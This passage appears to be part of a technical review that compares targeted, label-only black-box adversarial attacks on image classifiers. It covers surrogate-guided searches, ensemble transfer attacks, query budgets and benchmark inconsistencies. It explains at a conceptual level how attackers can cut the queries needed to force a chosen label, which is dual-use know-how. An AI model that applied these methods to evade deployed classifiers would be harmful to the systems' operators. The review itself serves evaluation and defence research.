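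An ablation would test whether the edges matter. Researchers could run the same patch search with no edge mask, and again with a mask that protects the same number of randomly placed pixels. If TEA with its real mask kept the target label at shorter distances than both, the edges would explain the improvement. Without that comparison, the evidence supports blending from a target picture in patches, but does not show how much the edges contribute. Swaminathan and Akgün suggest trying textures, colours or high-frequency details in place of edges, which would also help answer the question.

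### Borrowing a gradient from another model

In a transfer attack, the attacker runs an ordinary white-box attack on a surrogate and submits the result to the real classifier. This works when the two networks make similar mistakes. It can succeed with a single query, but *Guessing Smart* warns that it may fail completely if the defender makes the two networks less alike.

Using the surrogate as a guide within a query-based attack is safer. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) does this for an attacker who estimates gradients from queries. According to *Back in Black*, the attacker first uses queries to estimate α, the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the real one, and then tilts the random probes towards the surrogate's gradient by an amount that depends on α.

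With so many dimensions to search, even a surrogate that agrees only slightly with the real classifier is useful. On a flat boundary, matching a surrogate with α = 0.1 would take about 2,400 random probes of an ImageNet picture (calculated for this report from the HopSkipJumpAttack formula given earlier).

Ma and colleagues apply the idea to the boundary radius in their attack, Prior-OPT. They treat the directions suggested by one or more surrogates, together with random directions, as a small subspace, and approximate the part of the true gradient that lies in it. For one surrogate, the geometry is simple. Let v be a direction estimated from random queries, at right angles to the surrogate's direction, and let c be its cosine with the part of the gradient that the surrogate misses. The best combination of the two directions has a cosine with the true gradient of

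√(α² + (1 − α²)c²).

Sign-OPT's 200 queries give c ≈ 0.029 on an ImageNet picture. With α = 0.1, the combined cosine is 0.104, so nearly all the useful information comes from the surrogate. With α = 0.02, it is 0.035, and with a useless surrogate it falls back to 0.029. These figures are this report's own calculations and assume that the attacker combines the directions perfectly. In principle, a bad surrogate therefore does little harm, but the attacker needs some queries to find out how much weight to give it, because they can't tell from the surrogate's gradient alone how well it matches the real one.

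Ma and colleagues report that their approach significantly outperformed 11 other methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. This claim covers the experiments as a whole and doesn't establish how much of the advantage remains when the attacker must reach one chosen class.

Park, Miller and McLaughlin (2024), in *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, aim for even fewer queries. Their attack, SQBA, also uses a pre-trained surrogate to guide the search and the real classifier's labels to correct it. They report a success rate about five times that of the methods they compared it with, especially at 100 and 250 queries. This figure doesn't separate targeted from untargeted attacks, so it doesn't show that 250 queries are enough to reach a chosen label.

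### Why a chosen class transfers less well

A targeted transfer attack requires the surrogate and the real classifier to agree on the wrong label. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label from the real classifier is enough, so an attacker who pushes a cat picture towards "lynx" on the surrogate still succeeds if the real classifier returns "dalmatian".

In the earlier example with four classes, a targeted attack allows much less error in direction than an untargeted one. Suppose the attacker may move a distance of 6. The shortest route to any wrong label runs towards "lynx", and a direction more than 80 degrees off that route on either side can still lead to some wrong label. The shortest route to "dalmatian" allows an error of only 7 degrees on one side and 11 on the other. (These angles were calculated for this report.) A surrogate whose preferred direction is 20 degrees off this second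 route, towards "lynx", would therefore be good enough for an untargeted attack but useless by itself for reaching "dalmatian".

The same difficulty arises in high dimensions whenever competing classes surround the target, although the regions there don't have such simple angles. The surrogate has to reproduce the real network's balance between the target and its close competitors, as well as the features that make the source image look like a cat. This is easier for some targets than others, as the gap between "bicycle" and "road" in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* showed.

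Using many surrogates together can overcome much of the problem. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) uses 20 surrogate networks for targeted attacks on classifiers that return only labels. The attacker chooses another known network, VGG-19, to stand in for the real classifier. They build a change that fools the 20 surrogates, test it on VGG-19, and use its scores to adjust the weight of each surrogate. Repeating this produces a series of altered pictures, which the attacker submits to the real classifier one at a time until one gets the target label.

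The targeted success rate came close to 100% for five of the six networks tested. The rate for the sixth, a large vision transformer built very differently from most of the surrogates, rose from 18% to 63% over the series of queries.

In this attack, the attacker uses the real classifier's labels only to decide whether to submit the next picture. The attack still almost always reaches the target class on the five more familiar networks. So a target region that hardly any random direction reaches may be easy to hit for someone who knows twenty similar networks. This depends heavily on having the right networks to learn from, as the result for the transformer shows.

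### Comparing attackers with different resources

An attack's query count includes only the pictures submitted to the classifier under attack. It leaves out the work of training a surrogate and the gradients computed on it, which may number in the thousands. According to *Back in Black*, the method of Cheng, Dong and colleagues uses a surrogate trained independently on the same data as the classifier under attack. Such a surrogate is easy to get for ImageNet, because trained networks are freely available, but an outsider may have nothing comparable for a private classifier with its own classes.

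Comparing SQBA or Prior-OPT with HopSkipJumpAttack at equal query counts measures the combined effect of the surrogate and the search method. Researchers could separate the two by giving every method the same surrogate, for instance by starting HopSkipJumpAttack or CGBA-H from a picture already optimised on that surrogate. They could also repeat the tests with surrogates that are progressively less like the classifier under attack. TEA's comparison is fairer in this respect, because its rivals work from the same pairs of pictures and none of the attacks uses a surrogate.

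An image generator is also an extra resource, even though it doesn't classify anything. *Decision Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a diffusion model, which makes pictures by gradually removing noise. The attacker tries different random starting points for an edit until the classifier's label changes, then makes the edit progressively weaker. The paper reports fewer visible flaws than the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJumpAttack produce with similar numbers of queries. Much of this difference probably comes from what the diffusion model has learned about natural pictures, which the two older attacks can't use. The paper's claims are about changing the classifier's decision, which is easier than obtaining one chosen label.

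## How the query budget decides which method does best

Some attacks make most of their progress in the first thousand queries, while others start slowly and keep improving. A ranking made at one budget can therefore be wrong at another. Published rankings also depend on what counts as a success, how many pictures of the target class the attacker has, and how well the researchers ran the older methods.

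### What a budget stands for

Most papers treat the query budget as a single number, though it can reflect several different limits. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on classifiers whose internals the attacker can't see, lists rate limits, the price of queries and the attacker's wish to avoid suspicion. Most of these attacks produce runs of similar inputs, which an operator can monitor for. By contrast, the survey also describes a model that runs in encrypted form on the attacker's own computer, where the attacker can query it without limit.

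Swaminathan and Akgün designed TEA, their edge-informed attack, for budgets between a few hundred and a few thousand queries. They say practical limits are often in this range and mention commercial services that charge for each query, but they cite no service's terms, so the range is a plausible assumption. HopSkipJumpAttack's original tests stopped at 25,000 queries per image, partly because the researchers had limited computing power.

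Two attacks that use the same number of queries can take very different amounts of time, so a time limit would rank the methods somewhat differently from a query limit. HopSkipJumpAttack's 100 probes around a boundary point don't depend on one another, so a tester can run them all at once. In a binary search, each query depends on the previous answer, so the queries have to run one at a time.

Queries also need not count equally against the budget. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025), which deals with untargeted attacks, gives the example of content moderation, where some labels lead to a review or a penalty and others don't.

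### From 1,000 to 20,000 queries

Swaminathan and Akgün compared attacks at up to 20,000 queries. The table gives the median l2 distances for targeted attacks on ResNet-50. In the table, "TEA" means TEA for roughly the first 600 queries and CGBA-H after that. The table omits HopSkipJumpAttack because its results in these tests look faulty, for reasons given below.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
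|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEA | 41.1 | 29.7 | 18.3 | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| AHA | 52.1 | 33.2 | 18.4 | 8.6 | 6.4 |
| CGBA-H | 58.8 | 39.7 | 22.8 | 10.2 | 4.2 |
| CGBA | 80.7 | 69.0 | 48.7 | 22.1 | 6.6 |

TEA has a clear lead at 1,000 queries. AHA catches up by 5,000 and is very slightly ahead at 10,000. It then almost stops improving, and by 20,000 CGBA-H has overtaken it and nearly matches TEA.

With 1,000 queries, none of the attacks makes changes that are hard to see. At the median, TEA typically changes each colour value by 27 grey levels and CGBA-H by 39. After 5,000 queries, the best two attacks are still at 12 grey levels. So TEA has its large early lead while a person would still notice the changes at once, and the lead is small or gone by the time the changes are hard to see.

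Measured in queries instead of distance, TEA's lead over CGBA-H stayed at about 1,400 whether TEA had used 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 queries. For example, CGBA-H needed about 2,400 queries to get as close as TEA did with 1,000. (These figures are this report's own interpolations between the medians.) This makes sense because TEA hands over to CGBA-H, so the same method then continues from a better position. An extra 1,400 queries more than doubles a budget of 1,000 but adds only 7% to a budget of 20,000.

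By the same calculation, AHA needs about 800 more queries than TEA to match the distance TEA reaches after 1,000 queries, about 460 more to match it at 2,500, and almost no more at 5,000. TEA's saving of about 70% is for reducing the starting distance by 60%. The saving is about 44% for the distance TEA reaches after 1,000 queries and about 16% for the distance it reaches after 2,500.

TEA's head start doesn't always last. On VGG16 it stayed at 1,000 queries or more, but on ResNet-101 it shrank from 1,300 to about 500 by the 10,000th query. On the vision transformer, TEA was about 900 queries ahead of CGBA-H at first but had no lead left at 5,000. By 20,000 queries its median was 4.96, compared with 4.64 for CGBA-H alone. Perhaps the edge-informed start sometimes leads into a part of the target region whose nearest point is farther from the source. The difference could also be chance, since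 it is small and Swaminathan and Akgün don't report how much the medians vary between runs. They also warn that CGBA-H depends on random draws and can get trapped in a narrow region.

Plain CGBA's ranking changes the most as the query budget grows. On the transformer, its median after 1,000 queries was 64.5, far behind TEA's 38.5, but after 20,000 queries it had the best median of all the methods, at 4.26.

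### GuidedRay's comparison up to 5,000 queries

The next table gives some of the targeted success rates that Yuan and colleagues reported at fixed l-infinity bounds. Every attack except RayS had the same single picture of the target class. BounceAttack is a label-only method from 2024.

| Dataset and bound | Attack | 500 queries | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 0.2 | GuidedRay | 17.1% | 24.6% | 35.6% | 40.2% |
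| ImageNet, 0.2 | HopSkipJumpAttack | 15.0% | 18.3% | 25.5% | 35.5% |
| ImageNet, 0.2 | Tangent Attack | 14.7% | 16.7% | 27.1% | 33.3% |
| ImageNet, 0.2 | BounceAttack | 12.8% | 15.6% | 22.7% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | GuidedRay | 14.4% | 31.3% | 69.5% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | BounceAttack | 3.7% | 10.8% | 41.5% | 69.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | HopSkipJumpAttack | 3.5% | 8.7% | 31.8% | 51.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | RayS | 5.2% | 14.1% | 32.3% | 38.9% |

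GuidedRay comes first at every budget, though its lead on ImageNet at 500 queries is only 2.1 percentage points, which could be chance with 1,000 trials per attack. The order of the other attacks changes with the budget. On CIFAR-10, RayS is second at 500 and 1,000 queries but falls behind BounceAttack at 3,000 and behind HopSkipJumpAttack at 5,000. Extra queries don't help RayS in the many trials where it never finds a first direction.

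On ImageNet, GuidedRay has a milder form of the same problem. It found a first direction in only 42.0% of trials, so doubling the budget to 10,000 queries could add hardly anything to its 40.2% success rate. HopSkipJumpAttack gained ten points between 3,000 and 5,000 queries, while GuidedRay gained less than five. At that pace, HopSkipJumpAttack would pass 42% at about 6,300 queries (this report's extrapolation). It could need more, because success rates usually rise more slowly as the budget grows, but GuidedRay's lead with one reference probably doesn't last much beyond the budgets in the table.

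On CIFAR-100, GuidedRay's lead over BounceAttack also shrinks as the success rate rises. GuidedRay reached a 20% success rate after 2,628 queries and BounceAttack after 3,990, so GuidedRay needed 34% fewer. To reach 30%, GuidedRay needed 4,824 queries and BounceAttack 5,679, a difference of 15%. The 5,679 figure comes from runs of 10,000 queries, but Yuan and colleagues report success rates in the final attack comparison only up to 5,000 queries. Rates at 10,000 would show whether the order changes.

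### Adversarially trained models

A larger budget helps much less against an adversarially trained model. Yuan and colleagues attacked two such CIFAR-10 networks at the same bound of 0.03. One used ordinary adversarial training, and the other used TRADES, a variant that balances accuracy on normal images against keeping labels stable when images are slightly altered.

| Attack | Adversarial training, 500 queries | Adversarial training, 5,000 | TRADES, 500 | TRADES, 5,000 |
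|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuidedRay | 1.9% | 5.7% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 0.9% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| BounceAttack | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Tangent Attack | 0.6% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Sign-OPT | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

No attack's success rate passed 6%. Ten times as many queries raised HopSkipJumpAttack's success rate from 3.5% to 51.8% on the undefended network, but only from 0.9% to 1.2% (nine to twelve successes in 1,000 trials) on the adversarially trained one. Most of the successes on the adversarially trained network came within the first 500 queries, probably because those pictures already lay close to the target region.

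This suggests that the bound limits these attacks more than the budget does. For most pictures, there may be no point in the target region within 0.03 of the source, so no number of queries would be enough. But the attacks could also be getting stuck while closer points exist. GuidedRay's success rate was still rising at 5,000 queries and was more than four times the next best, so the other attacks must have missed some adversarial pictures within the bound. A targeted white-box attack on the same networks would give a better idea of how many more there are, but Yuan and colleagues don't report one.

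The defended and undefended networks also come from different collections, so they may differ in more than the defence. Those other differences could explain a drop of a few percentage points, but hardly one from 81.0% to 5.7%.

### What counts as a success

The survey *Back in Black* separates three conditions that a paper may impose on a successful attack: the label must be wrong (or the chosen one), the attack must finish within a query budget, and the change must stay within a bound. Papers impose different combinations of these conditions. For example, the survey compares two untargeted, score-based attacks, both tested on the ImageNet network Inception v3. Their reported success rates are 92.2% and 100%, but only the first attack had to keep its changes within a bound, so the higher rate doesn't show that the second is better.

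The TEA paper counts an attack as successful when it reduces the starting distance by a set percentage, rather than when it meets a fixed bound. On ResNet-50, where the starting distance is probably about 140, a 50% reduction leaves 70, or 46 grey levels per colour value, and a 75% reduction leaves 35, or 23 grey levels (calculated for this report). A typical run of TEA, AHA or CGBA-H achieves the 50% reduction within 1,000 queries but still misses a fixed l2 bound of 10 after 5,000.

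A relative criterion also treats pairs of pictures unequally. If one pair starts 160 apart and another 80, halving the distance leaves the first pair 80 apart, which is where the second pair started. The criterion is still useful for measuring how fast an attack reduces the distance, which is Swaminathan and Akgün's main interest.

Fixed bounds have a different weakness. When many runs end near the bound, a small shift in it can change the success rate a great deal. In HopSkipJumpAttack's original targeted tests on ImageNet, the median l-infinity distance after 5,000 queries was 0.219, so fewer than half of the runs count as successes at a bound of 0.2 and slightly more than half do at 0.22.

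With a bound somewhat above 0.2, HopSkipJumpAttack would probably beat GuidedRay on ImageNet at 5,000 queries. Nearly every GuidedRay run that found a direction also finished within 0.2, so a looser bound could raise its success rate by only about two points. HopSkipJumpAttack always has a picture with the target label, so its success rate would keep rising as the bound grew. Changes larger than 0.2 would be even easier to see, though.

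Suya and colleagues find that, against neural networks, attacks that estimate gradients tend to do better when the aim is the smallest possible change to the input, while attacks that don't estimate gradients tend to do better when the change must stay within a fixed bound, especially an l-infinity one. HopSkipJumpAttack and CGBA-H are in the first group, and RayS and GuidedRay are in the second. A comparison that uses only one of these criteria therefore tends to favour one group.

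### Averages that leave out the failures

Many papers report the average number of queries for only successful runs, so an attack that succeeds only on easy pictures can look very efficient. The table uses Yuan and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 5,000 queries. The last two columns are this report's own calculations and assume that every failed run used the full budget.

| Attack | Success rate | Average over successes | Average over all trials | Queries spent per success |
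|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuidedRay | 81.0% | 1,628 | 2,270 | 2,800 |
| BounceAttack | 69.5% | 2,568 | 3,310 | 4,800 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 51.8% | 2,556 | 3,730 | 7,200 |
| RayS | 38.9% | 1,664 | 3,700 | 9,500 |

When queries are averaged over successful attacks only, RayS needs almost as few as GuidedRay and far fewer than BounceAttack. When the queries used in failed attacks are included, RayS needs twice as many per success as BounceAttack and more than three times as many as GuidedRay. Yuan and colleagues note that these averages should be read together with the success rates, and they report both side by side.

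Even when a summary includes failed trials, the size of an improvement depends on the measure. In one set of ImageNet runs, GuidedRay reached a 30% success rate with 59% fewer queries than HopSkipJumpAttack (1,647 compared with 4,043), and the area under its curve of success rate against queries was 30% larger. But its average number of queries over all trials, with each failure counted as 5,000, was only 9% lower, at about 3,460 compared with 3,810 (again calculated for this report). This difference is much smaller because about 60% of the trials failed with either attack, and each failure adds the same 5,000 queries to both averages.

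### When extra pictures are worth more than extra queries

The number of reference pictures can matter more than the query budget. On ImageNet, GuidedRay succeeded in 36.2% of trials with thirty references and 500 queries. With one reference, it needed 3,000 queries to reach 35.6%. Comparing an attack that has thirty references with one that has a single reference could therefore hide a sixfold difference in budget.

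Choosing the best of fifty pictures cut the distance of CGBA's first boundary point from about 85 to below 55 and used around 110 extra queries. With a single picture, CGBA-H needed about 1,000 queries to reach a median distance of 56 on ResNet-50. TEA led at 1,000 queries when each attack had one picture. If CGBA-H and AHA started from the best of fifty, they might catch up with TEA much sooner, unless TEA gained as much from the choice. Neither of the two comparisons above tests the older methods with several pictures to choose from.

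The same problem arises with surrogate models. Suya and colleagues found papers that compared a new attack with older ones that had less knowledge. In one case, they gave surrogate models to the older attack, and the results overturned the newer paper's claim to do better. GuidedRay's comparison is fair in this respect because Yuan and colleagues left out SQBA, Prior-OPT and other attacks that need a trained model. However, it doesn't show defenders which attack would do best if the attacker had a suitable surrogate.

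### One baseline with very different results

A new attack looks better if the old ones perform badly in the comparison. Several papers have run the same older attacks on the same type of network, so readers can check their results against one another. The table shows median targeted l2 distances on ResNet-50.

| Attack | Where the figures come from | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
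| HopSkipJumpAttack | Original tests | 72.0 | 38.8 | 11.0 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | CGBA tests | 64.3 | 34.6 | 8.0 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | TEA tests | 86.8 | 83.3 | 79.6 |
| AHA | CGBA tests | 56.6 | 23.0 | 8.2 |
| AHA | TEA tests | 52.1 | 18.4 | 6.4 |
| CGBA-H | CGBA tests | 56.0 | 21.8 | 4.0 |
| CGBA-H | TEA tests | 58.8 | 22.8 | 4.2 |

Between 1,000 and 20,000 queries, HopSkipJumpAttack's median falls by only 8% in the TEA tests, compared with 85% in its original tests and 88% in the CGBA tests. At 20,000 queries, the TEA median is ten times the CGBA median. The original tests used only 100 pictures, and each of the three groups drew its own pairs, but differences between samples can't explain a gap that large.

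For VGG16, Swaminathan and Akgün report, without comment, a median of exactly 85.219 for HopSkipJumpAttack after 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 queries. In the CGBA tests on the same type of network, the median fell from 30.6 to 7.1 between 5,000 and 20,000 queries. An unchanged median over 15,000 queries means that the typical run had stopped making progress, most likely because of a setting or an error in the program.

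The other two attacks in the table don't have this problem. CGBA-H's medians in the two sets of tests agree to within 5%, and AHA did better in the TEA tests than in the CGBA tests. Only the curves showing TEA far ahead of HopSkipJumpAttack should be disregarded.

Smaller disagreements still affect the ranking. In the CGBA tests, CGBA-H was ahead of AHA on ResNet-50 at every budget, though only by 0.5 at 1,000 queries. In the TEA tests, AHA was ahead until some point between 10,000 and 15,000 queries, so the two papers' results disagree on which method is better at 5,000. Neither paper reports how much the medians would change with different random draws or different pairs, which would be the first thing to check.

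HopSkipJumpAttack's results in the GuidedRay comparison look sound because they are consistent with its original tests. On CIFAR-10, the original median l-infinity distance after 5,000 queries was 0.028, so slightly more than half of the runs would have finished within 0.03. Yuan and colleagues report 51.8%, although on a larger network. On ImageNet, the original median was 0.219, so somewhat less than half of the runs would have finished within 0.2. Yuan and colleagues report 35.5% on a different network.

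HopSkipJumpAttack is also the only attack that appears in both the TEA and GuidedRay comparisons, but its results in one of them are unusable, so we can't compare the two new methods through it. The comparisons also use different distances and different networks, so the two papers don't show whether TEA or GuidedRay does better at a given budget.

### Benchmarks and newer models

An independent benchmark can avoid many of these problems by running every attack in the same way. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) implements 29 query-based attacks and 30 transfer-based attacks in one shared program and reports 14,950 evaluations on CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet. CISA did best among the attacks that see only labels, but neither the TEA comparison nor the GuidedRay comparison includes it.

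The benchmark covers methods published between 2017 and 2023, which excludes TEA and GuidedRay. Its analysis of query budgets covers untargeted attacks, so it can't confirm or rule out the changes in ranking described above. It does confirm that many kinds of attack need more queries for pictures far from the decision boundary, which is part of the explanation for high query counts.

Zheng and colleagues also found that newer designs, such as ConvNeXt-T and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, resisted query-based attacks better than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Researchers still test new attacks mainly on older networks. Yuan and colleagues used ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, which are about ten years old, and the newest network in the TEA tests is a vision transformer from 2020. If older networks are easier to attack, the published query counts may be too low for current ones.

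For targeted attacks, though, the effect of the network's age depends on the query budget and the attack. After 1,000 queries, every attack in the TEA tests was closer to the source on the transformer than on ResNet-50. CGBA-H, for example, had a median distance of 49.4 on the transformer and 58.8 on ResNet-50. By 20,000 queries, TEA, AHA and CGBA-H were all farther from the source on the transformer, and only plain CGBA was still closer. Testing at a single budget could therefore also lead to the wrong conclusion about which network is more robust.

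A brief search in October 2026 found no targeted label-only tests on image classifiers released in 2025 or 2026, though a longer search might find some. Some of the newest work, such as *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (January 2026), aims for any wrong label rather than a chosen one. For now, the query counts in this literature come mostly from tests on networks that are several years old.
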